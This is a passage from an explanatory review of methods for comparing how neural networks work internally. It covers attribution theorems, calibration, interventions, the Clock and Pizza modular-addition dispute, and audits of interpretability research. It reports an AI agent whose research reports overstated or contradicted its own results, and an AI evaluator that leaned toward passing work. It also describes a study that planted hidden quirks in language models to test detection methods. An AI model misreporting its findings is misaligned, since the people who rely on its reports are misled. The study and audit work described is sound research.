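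The explanation may also describe something the model doesn't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of an SAE feature for confessing past faults that appears only after fine-tuning. Its appearance doesn't show that the fine-tuned model uses it. Even a real difference in representation may not affect behaviour. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), models with very similar representations functioned alike, but so did many models with dissimilar ones.

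### What attributions can't reveal

For attributions, there is a proof of how little the scores may reveal. Take four versions of one applicant who differ only in income, and three models that use nothing else. The attributions explain the prediction at an income of 40, with 20 as the baseline:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output at 20 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Output at 35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
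| Output at 40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Output at 45 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Attribution to income** | **+0.2** | **+0.2** | **−0.2** |

Models 1 and 2 get the same attribution, although a small rise in income helps the applicant in one and hurts them in the other. Models 1 and 3 behave identically between 35 and 45 but get opposite attributions.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method with two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the gap between the output and its baseline average:

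$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline distribution. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorem concerns a researcher who looks at the attributions and guesses which of two ways the output changes as one feature moves within a set distance of its actual value. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of guessing right when the first or the second behaviour is the true one, each taken for the worst-case model. The theorem states that

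$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

which a coin toss also achieves. There are two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the range in question, as 20 is outside 35 to 45. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition, but linear models don't.

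The theorem is about the worst case, so explanation methods may work better on networks produced by training. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks on each of eight datasets. They checked whether the methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in nearly every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

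The theorem doesn't cover probes, circuits or similarity scores. It also doesn't make the attributions wrong for their defined purpose, which is to divide the gap from the baseline. The gradient is reliable for very small changes, and researchers can test larger ones by running the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs would detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten features over 90% of the time, without false alarms.

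Knowing more about the models also helps. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the functions the model could be to a less complex set. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones.

### Calibrating on known cases

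Before comparing two models, a researcher can test the whole pipeline on pairs of models for which the answer is known. The pipeline should find no difference between models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. It should also detect a planted difference, such as when one model was trained on data with a shortcut and the other on data without it.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, introduced this approach for similarity scores. Their known-same pairs were BERT models with different pre-training seeds. For the known-different pairs, they compared a BERT layer with a copy from which they had deleted principal components, the main directions of variation, starting with the smallest. They recorded how much they had to delete before the distance exceeded the distance between seeds, and how far the accuracy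 of a sentiment probe had fallen from its original 80%:

| Measure | Components deleted | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed most of the damage. PWCCA, which is based on correlations between the best-matching directions in two models, detected the damage earliest but did badly on the known-same pairs. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

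However, two models that differ only in their random seed cannot always serve as a known-same pair. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 BERT models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. The models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences designed to expose a reliance on shared words, and all three measures partly tracked these differences. A pipeline that distinguishes two such models may therefore be detecting a real difference, so the researcher should check that known-same models also behave alike on unusual inputs.

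Models trained from the same recipe with different seeds also have the same width and usually similar confidence, so comparing them won't reveal a false alarm like the one in the credit example. Comparing a model with a copy whose log-odds are doubled would reveal it. The number of pairs matters too, because even if 20 independent comparisons of models known to work the same way produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper 95% limit).

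In more recent work, Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five models on data with an added shortcut, a cue that revealed the correct label always, sometimes or only by chance, depending on the group. They then checked whether 24 similarity measures rated models from the same group as more alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA scored 1.00 for one type of image classifier but 0.38 for BERT on film reviews, where no measure scored above 0.64. BERT models trained with two recipes could easily rely on different cues even if CKA shows no difference between them.

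Attribution methods have failed similar tests. MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?* describes an experiment in which Yilun Zhou and colleagues weakened every natural link between images and labels, then added an obvious cue. Nearly all the attribution should have fallen on the cue, but most methods barely reached the 50% expected from a random map. The methods were also better at finding a cue than at showing that there was none, which is a problem when only one of two models uses the cue.

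In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tested a method for comparing mechanisms on models they built by hand to use known algorithms. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers that implement each. Their method creates variants of a model by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, then tests whether representations alone can separate one model's variants from the other model. A score of 1 means that they can't. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01.

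Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect-object task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This result matches earlier circuit studies, but it calibrates the score less well than the hand-written algorithms do, because the "known" answer comes from interpretability research and the families also differ in training data and architecture.

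A method that detects a planted difference may still miss a natural one. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used several training methods and roughly matched how often the models showed each quirk. One detection method, which uses a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models. The figure fell to 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk from another model's outputs, and to 10.8% when the quirk was worked into the original preference-training data. A calibration test should therefore plant the same difference in several ways.

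### Inputs on which the explanations disagree

If two explanations correctly describe how two models differ, they should imply different outputs for some inputs. For the earlier models that output $x_1$ and $x_2$, one such input is (1, 0). For real models, the researcher has to construct the inputs.

Take the French news classifiers from seeds 1 and 3, whose maps suggest that one relies on style and the other on political nouns. A researcher could make two edited versions of each of 100 articles. One changes the style words and punctuation but keeps the nouns, and the other replaces the political nouns but keeps everything else. Here are two invented sets of results, as the average fall in the log-odds of the original label:

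| | Maps correct: seed 1 | Maps correct: seed 3 | Maps misleading: seed 1 | Maps misleading: seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style edit | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Noun edit | 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

In the first set, each model responds more to the edit of the words its own map highlights. In the second, the seed 1 model responds twice as strongly as the other model to both edits, which could happen just because it is more confident. If the researcher had made only the style edit, both sets of results would have seemed to support the maps. The researcher should also edit a similar number of words that neither map highlights, because any awkward edit may lower a model's confidence.

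Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ran this kind of test on 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets. In the training data, a string was valid if it had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and every such string was also properly nested. A model could therefore be almost perfect by counting or by checking the nesting. The test strings had equal numbers but bad nesting:

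| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `())(` | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| `))((` | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |

Many of the models clustered around counting or nesting. A small third group called a string valid if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that neither explanation predicts. A researcher who tested only strings like the second one would have mistaken this group for nesting models, so the inputs should also distinguish the two explanations from simple alternatives.

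Li and colleagues could partly predict a model's rule from its attention on ordinary strings. Models with heads that tracked nesting errors were more likely to follow the nesting rule. But when the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier symbols, models with one type of these heads followed the nesting rule more closely. The presence of that type helped to predict the nesting rule, even though its attention pattern had been working against the rule. A successful prediction is good evidence that two models behave differently, but it doesn't show which component is responsible.

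### Interventions with matched controls

Interventions can show which component is responsible, but they easily go wrong even in one model, as *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) shows with GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated list of four words, and the intervention set an attention head's output to zero.

GPT-2 mixes its heads' outputs before passing them on, so a head's output has to be zeroed before the mixing. An existing implementation zeroed a slice of the result after the mixing. Its estimates of the heads' importance had a correlation of only 0.06 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. Code that is correct for one architecture but wrong for another could make two models appear to differ when they don't.

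Accuracy is also a poor measure of the effect. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the lists right but 0% of a set of addition problems, so no intervention could lower its score on addition. Huang instead used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still fall when accuracy is zero.

When comparing two models, the choice of metric can make equal effects look different. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the correct one leads by 4 in log-odds in model A and by 1 in model B. Disabling some heads cuts both leads by 2. Accuracy stays at 100% in A but drops from 100% to 0% in B, and the log-probability of the correct answer falls by 0.11 in A and 1.0 in B. Only the change in the lead is the same in both models, and even this measure can mislead if one model's log-odds are generally larger. It's therefore best to compare each model's effect with that of control interventions in the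 same model.

Huang chose the five most important heads on 100 examples and tested them on 100 others. Disabling them lowered the log-probability by 0.412. As controls, Huang disabled 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads, which lowered it by averages of 0.029 and 0.051. No control set lowered it as much as the chosen heads did, so p was 0.001 in both comparisons.

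It was less clear whether the heads were specific to copying. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, but this difference wasn't significant against random heads (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave p = 0.274. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the same test gave p = 0.001. These results don't show that only DistilGPT2 has heads specialised for copying, because none of the p-values tests the difference between the two models, and DistilGPT2 was also less accurate at copying (90%).

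The effect of an intervention also depends on the inputs. In the bracket models, making attention uniform lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it had large effects on the strings that separated the rules. So two models may respond alike to an intervention on ordinary inputs but differently on inputs built to tell them apart.

When an intervention adds a direction to a model's activations, the control should add a direction of the same length. Jalal-Kamali found that adding the probe's direction to Llama's activations raised the target behaviour from 0% to 86%, while a random direction of the same length had no effect. A random direction is a fairly weak control, because it probably has little to do with anything the model uses. A direction for an unrelated property would be a stricter control. Jalal-Kamali compared the behaviour of six models but could intervene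 in only one, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other five work differently inside.

Interventions can also change how the rest of the network operates. Geng (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits using a standard test that replaces the signals outside the circuit. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method used to find the circuits, the test gave a higher score to the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well. A gap between two models' circuit scores could also come from the intervention's effect on the rest of the network.

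An intervention can even succeed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests for this by giving language models extra pathways, which stay inactive on all the benchmark's ordinary prompts. If an intervention changes a model's answer, the researchers switch off the extra pathways and repeat the intervention. If the answer then changes back, the intervention worked through an extra pathway that played no part in the model's normal answers.

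## What happened to published claims when they were re-examined

Researchers have re-examined a handful of published claims about how models differ and found that several were wrong or weaker than first reported. We can't estimate from these cases what share of comparative claims would hold up, because researchers are more likely to re-examine a claim that is famous, surprising or easy to test, and probably more likely to publish the result if the claim fails.

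### Two ways to add on a circle

The most complete case concerns small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. They reported that networks solve this task with qualitatively different algorithms, and that which of the two main ones a network uses depends on how much it relies on attention.

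Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The number $a$ gets the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/59$, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency, and the network represents $a$ by the point $(\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a)$. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, using identities such as

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

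This means multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do that because it multiplies each token's content by a weight that depends on the tokens.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead:

$$\tfrac12(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b) = \cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\Bigl(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\Bigr)$$

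All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies halfway out towards 3, and the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies further out in the same direction. On the clock, 7 and 11 also add up to 6, and their midpoint lies halfway out towards 9, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. To find the sum, the network therefore only needs to compute which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

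Recovering the full sum from the midpoint requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily. For example, $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, so it roughly doubles the midpoint's half-angle.

The algorithm fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums are different. Networks avoid this problem by combining circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

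For one circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \Bigl|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Bigr|\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$$

Because of the extra factor, a Pizza network's score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, unlike a Clock network's score.

### The evidence for two algorithms

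Zhong and colleagues first compared two trained networks. Model A had fixed attention, which gave every token the same weight, and Model B had ordinary trainable attention. They turned the predicted differences into two metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Pizza predicts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | How similarly an output responds to small changes in the two inputs' embeddings | Near 1 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
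| Distance irrelevance | Spread of the right answer's score among pairs equally far apart, divided by its overall spread | Below 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also removed all but one circle from the embeddings. Model A's accuracy then dropped to zero for pairs of inputs certain distances apart, as the Pizza formula predicts, while Model B's accuracy didn't depend on distance. This is good evidence because the two algorithms predict different errors under this intervention. The formulas' fit to the outputs is less decisive, because with one circle left, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in Model A's outputs, but the supposedly wrong Clock formula still explained 75%.

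Comparing two networks supports only a claim about those two models. To support a claim about the training recipe, Zhong and colleagues trained many more networks, mixing fixed and trainable attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention scored as Pizzas and those with mostly trainable attention as Clocks, with a fairly clear boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of trainable attention to become Clocks.

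This comparison left out most of the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, had embeddings close enough to circles to be included. The rest used other arrangements, such as lines or three-dimensional curves, which the paper leaves for later study.

### The re-examination

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. They treat the original result as an apparent counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits.

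They studied the first layer of neurons after attention, where the two algorithms should look different. Before its non-linear step, each neuron there receives an input of roughly this form:

$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R)$$

The phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ excite the neuron most. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped neurons with the same frequency, instead of interpreting them one by one, and looked at the shape that each group's inputs form over all pairs $(a, b)$. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the shape is a flat disc made up of Pizza's midpoints. If the phases are unrelated, it is a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions.

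A later study examined one group of neurons in each of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a Pizza and a Clock. In both groups, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. Both shapes were discs, so the published Clock had the geometry of a Pizza.

If two dimensions capture 99% of the variance, a neuron's phases typically differ by no more than about 11°, or two steps on a circle of 59 numbers. This follows because, when the phases differ by an angle $D$, a share $\sin^2(D/2)$ of the neuron's variance lies outside the disc. That share is half at 90° but only 0.8% at 10°.

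#### Comparing hundreds of networks

They then trained one-layer networks with different seeds. (The main text gives 703 as the total number of networks, but the appendix gives it as the number for each architecture.) Besides the two types of transformer, they included two simple networks without attention. MLP-Add receives the sum of the two embeddings, and MLP-Concat receives them side by side.

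For every neuron, they recorded the pair $(a, b)$ that excited it most, and compared the distribution of these pairs between architectures. Their measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, is 0 for identical distributions. They applied the same measure to the two metrics from 2023:

| Architectures compared | Strongest input pair | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and trainable attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
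| MLP-Add and fixed attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| MLP-Add and trainable attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Concat and trainable attention | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| MLP-Concat and fixed attention | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two transformers are the most similar pair in every column. The first column suggests their neurons have nearly the same phases, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call the difference in that column "subtle". But every comparison in the table is statistically significant, including the three between the transformers.

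The p-values in the first column are hard to interpret because the test shuffled 20,000 sampled neuron positions instead of whole training runs. It would also help to know the distance between two random halves of the runs from one architecture, as a noise floor for the 0.034.

The other two columns don't have this problem, because each network contributes one point. They amount to the seed-label permutation test described earlier, which rejects the hypothesis that the two types of attention are interchangeable. The gap in gradient symmetricity is large, and the paper's table labels it a "very strong difference". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the two transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics". The architectures also had different learning rates and weight decay, so attention may not account for the whole gap.

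The re-examination undermines the metrics as evidence for the Clock algorithm. MLP-Concat has no attention, yet it has the low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance that the 2023 paper associated with Clocks, at the extreme end of both scales. A network can apparently get such scores just by having neurons with unequal phases. Zhong and colleagues had computed gradient symmetricity from 100 random combinations of inputs and output. With all 205,379 combinations, the scores of the two kinds of transformer still overlapped, so neither metric can reliably classify a single network.

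To check deeper networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used Betti numbers, which count a shape's separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 seeds of each one-, two- and three-layer network, both kinds of transformer mostly formed discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. This test can't distinguish two circuits that form the same shape in different ways, and it tends to misclassify a circle with a small hole as a disc.

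#### What the theorem assumes

The paper also has a theorem, which says that the first-layer shape must be a disc or a torus and can't be the circle of summed angles that Clock requires. It has four main conditions:

- Every neuron in the group has exactly the form $N(a,b)$ above, with one shared frequency.
- The group has at least two neurons.
- The two phases of a neuron have the same probability distribution, which is plausible because $a+b = b+a$.
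- The phases vary continuously and aren't restricted to a few values.

The first condition assumes a sum of one term that depends on $a$ and another that depends on $b$. Such a sum can't contain the product $\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b$, which defines a Clock, so the condition rules out the Clock from the start. The argument therefore depends on whether trained neurons have this form.

Neurons in networks trained on modular addition mostly fit formulas with a single frequency. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted such formulas to neurons in networks with many different settings. Replacing the first-layer neurons with the fitted versions usually left accuracy unchanged. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds a single frequency per neuron. However, *A Counterexample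 to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron needn't settle on a single frequency.

However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few first-layer neurons in the networks with trainable attention also contain a term in $a+b$, and they describe attention as a weak non-linearity. These networks therefore do a little of the multiplication that defines a Clock.

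The theorem also counts any difference between the phases, however small, as the torus case. A real group whose phases differ by a few degrees has four dimensions in principle, but nearly all its variance is in the disc. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how different two real networks are, and the measured distances are more useful.

#### Same algorithm or not?

Whether these networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail counts as part of the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues say that all of them use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a rule for identifying a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer fits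 all the frequencies well.

At this level, Clock and Pizza networks share an algorithm. But in May 2025, McCracken and colleagues wrote that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features, much as one programmer might write a search procedure with a linked list and another might write it with a queue. By December, the same group was arguing that the circuits' geometry was equivalent too.

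The networks' first-layer geometry is nearly the same, apart from a small shift in the phases. Their gradients differ clearly on average, but not for every pair of networks. The claim that the two types of attention produce separate algorithms has therefore not held up well. The narrower claim that trainable attention makes networks treat their two inputs less symmetrically has survived. The re-examination doesn't repeat the single-circle experiment, in which the two original models made different errors.

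The original interpretation is still in use. In August 2026, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* cited Zhong and colleagues for "qualitatively different Clock and Pizza mechanisms".

Claims that networks use the same algorithm can also fail. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use one algorithm, a generalisation of the Clock, for all group operations, which include modular addition and combining permutations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later refuted this claim by analysing networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and finding a different mechanism.

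### The dispute over attention

An earlier argument depended on how much explanations vary by chance. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers that compute a weighted average over the words of a text. Researchers often read the weights as a measure of which words mattered. For many texts, Jain and Wallace found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they concluded that the weights don't explain the prediction.

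Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. To judge how different the "very different" alternative weights were, they trained eight models that were identical except for their random seed and measured how much the attention weights changed. On short film-review sentences, the weights were quite stable across seeds, so the alternative weights were unusual. On hospital records of patients without diabetes, changing the seed alone changed the weights a lot, so the alternatives were much less surprising.

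Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, and a single trained model might not be able to produce all of them. They instead trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending to different words. They then transplanted attention weights into a simpler classifier. The original model's weights helped this classifier much more than the weights from the models trained to attend differently, so the original weights had captured something about the task.

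These results don't show that attention weights are a reliable explanation. On some datasets, a model with equal weights for every word did about as well, so there was nothing for the weights to explain. The reply narrowed the claim to say that alternative weights exist, but that their existence means little until we know how much the weights vary between seeds, which differs by dataset.

### Audits of research practice

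Audits cover more papers than these disputes do, but they assess whether researchers supported their claims properly, not whether the claims are true. They also include work by both people and AI systems, and the results for the two shouldn't be combined.

#### Papers by people

*Position*, from May 2026, audits ten papers by human researchers, including several of the best-known ones on circuits and sparse autoencoders. One person read each paper and coded whether it stated its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out the claimed mechanism:

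| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have a section on identification assumptions? | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Does it test whether an assumption is false? | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Does it treat a validation score as if it established the mechanism? | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, "partly" means that the paper discusses some assumptions without giving them a section.

The last question is the most relevant to comparisons. For example, in the small network with nodes A and B, a one-node circuit passed its validation test even though the other node could perform the same function. The two papers that treated the issues separately were both about failures of interpretability methods. In one, by Makelov and colleagues, changing the activations along the seemingly correct direction had the expected effect, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

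The ten papers were chosen deliberately, so they can't show how common these omissions are. The paper extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and neither found a section on identification assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would have missed one in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether assumptions were disclosed at all (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement). The number of papers that treated validation as proof was 19 or 26, depending on the rule for resolving disagreements.

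#### People and AI systems side by side

In February 2026, *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were published projects by people, and an AI agent had produced the other 20. Half of the agent's projects tested claims from established work, and half explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. A second AI system then read each report, ran the code and filled in a checklist. It did this three times, and an item counted as failed if it failed in any run.

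The most common consistency failure was missing statistics. To pass this item, a project had to report error bars, confidence intervals or tests for its main results and explain what variability they captured. The overall failure rate was 80%, but it hides a big difference:

| Who did the research | Failed on statistics | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4 of 10 | 6 |
| AI agent | 20 of 20 | 0 |

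All six passes were among the ten human projects, which would have a probability of about 0.0004 if passing had nothing to do with who did the research. But the researchers selected the human projects from published work, and the 20 others all came from one agent, so the table doesn't compare people and AI systems in general.

Some of the agent's reports contradicted their own results. One said the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit for indirect object identification, although the circuit on its own retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it favoured the wrong name. In another project, disabling the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. A third report gave a correlation of 0.66 based on only the first 20 examples, whereas the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

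Human experts filled in the same checklist, one expert per project, and agreed with the AI evaluator on more than 80% of items. Agreement was higher for most of the consistency items. However, the experts had co-written the study, and the AI evaluator sometimes leaned toward passing a project when the checklist was ambiguous. A project could also pass the statistics item with statistics that didn't fit its claim, such as error bars over test examples for a claim about training recipes.

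#### AI systems repeating human research

In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues gave three AI research systems the central claims of 16 recent interpretability papers. The systems couldn't see the papers or their code, so they had to design their own experiments. Three human experts and two language models scored all 48 attempts on how well the systems used data, designed and ran the experiments, and analysed the results.

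The human experts gave Wang and colleagues' own system scores between 83% and 92% on these four aspects. The scores describe how sound the system's work was, so a system could score well even if its results contradicted the original paper, as long as it explained the discrepancy plausibly. They are therefore evidence that AI systems can carry out such checks, but not that 83% to 92% of the claims were true.

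Researchers could estimate the missing survival rate with a similar set-up. They would draw comparative claims at random from published papers, fix in advance what counts as a successful replication, and report the outcome for each claim. With 16 claims, the estimate would still be rough. If 12 replicated, the 95% interval would run from about 48% to 93%.

### Claims that held

Later tests have supported some comparative claims. Circuit studies had suggested that GPT-2 and Pythia models identify indirect objects in different ways, and Sun and Toneva's comparison of representations also separated the two families. But they used this case partly to validate their method, so the agreement is less independent than a replication would be.

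A claim about timing also held. Earlier work had found that several kinds of specialised circuit begin to form after a model has read roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens, across models of different sizes. Trott found the same pattern in Pythia's 1-back heads, which attend to the previous token. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in their strength across all seeds and sizes.

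Trott also found that attention to the previous token appeared earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak in larger models. Each size had nine seeds, so one unusual training run is unlikely to explain the differences. But the measure uses only the strongest head in each model, and the largest model has 384 heads while the smallest has 24, so some of the difference may come from the number of heads.

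The table adds three results from earlier sections. "Fell" means later evidence contradicted or failed to support the main claim, and "narrowed" means a weaker version survived.

| Claim | What later tests found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and trainable attention lead to separate algorithms for modular addition | Nearly the same first-layer geometry, but different gradients on average | Narrowed |
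| Networks use one algorithm for all group operations | A different mechanism in networks trained on permutations | Fell |
| Attention weights don't explain predictions | Alternative weights were unusual on one dataset but not on another, judged by variation between seeds | Narrowed |
| Thousands of features exist only in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B | Most failed checks for features that only look exclusive | Fell for most features |
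| Vision and language models converge as they grow | The trend in neighbourhoods survived calibration, but the trend in overall geometry mostly didn't | Narrowed |
| Probes show that training gave BERT a representation of sentiment | No layer could be distinguished from copies with random weights | Fell on this test |
| GPT-2 and Pythia identify indirect objects differently | A second method also separated the two families | Held |
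| Specialised heads form at a similar point in training across model sizes | Nine seeds at each of four sizes agreed for previous-token heads | Held within Pythia |
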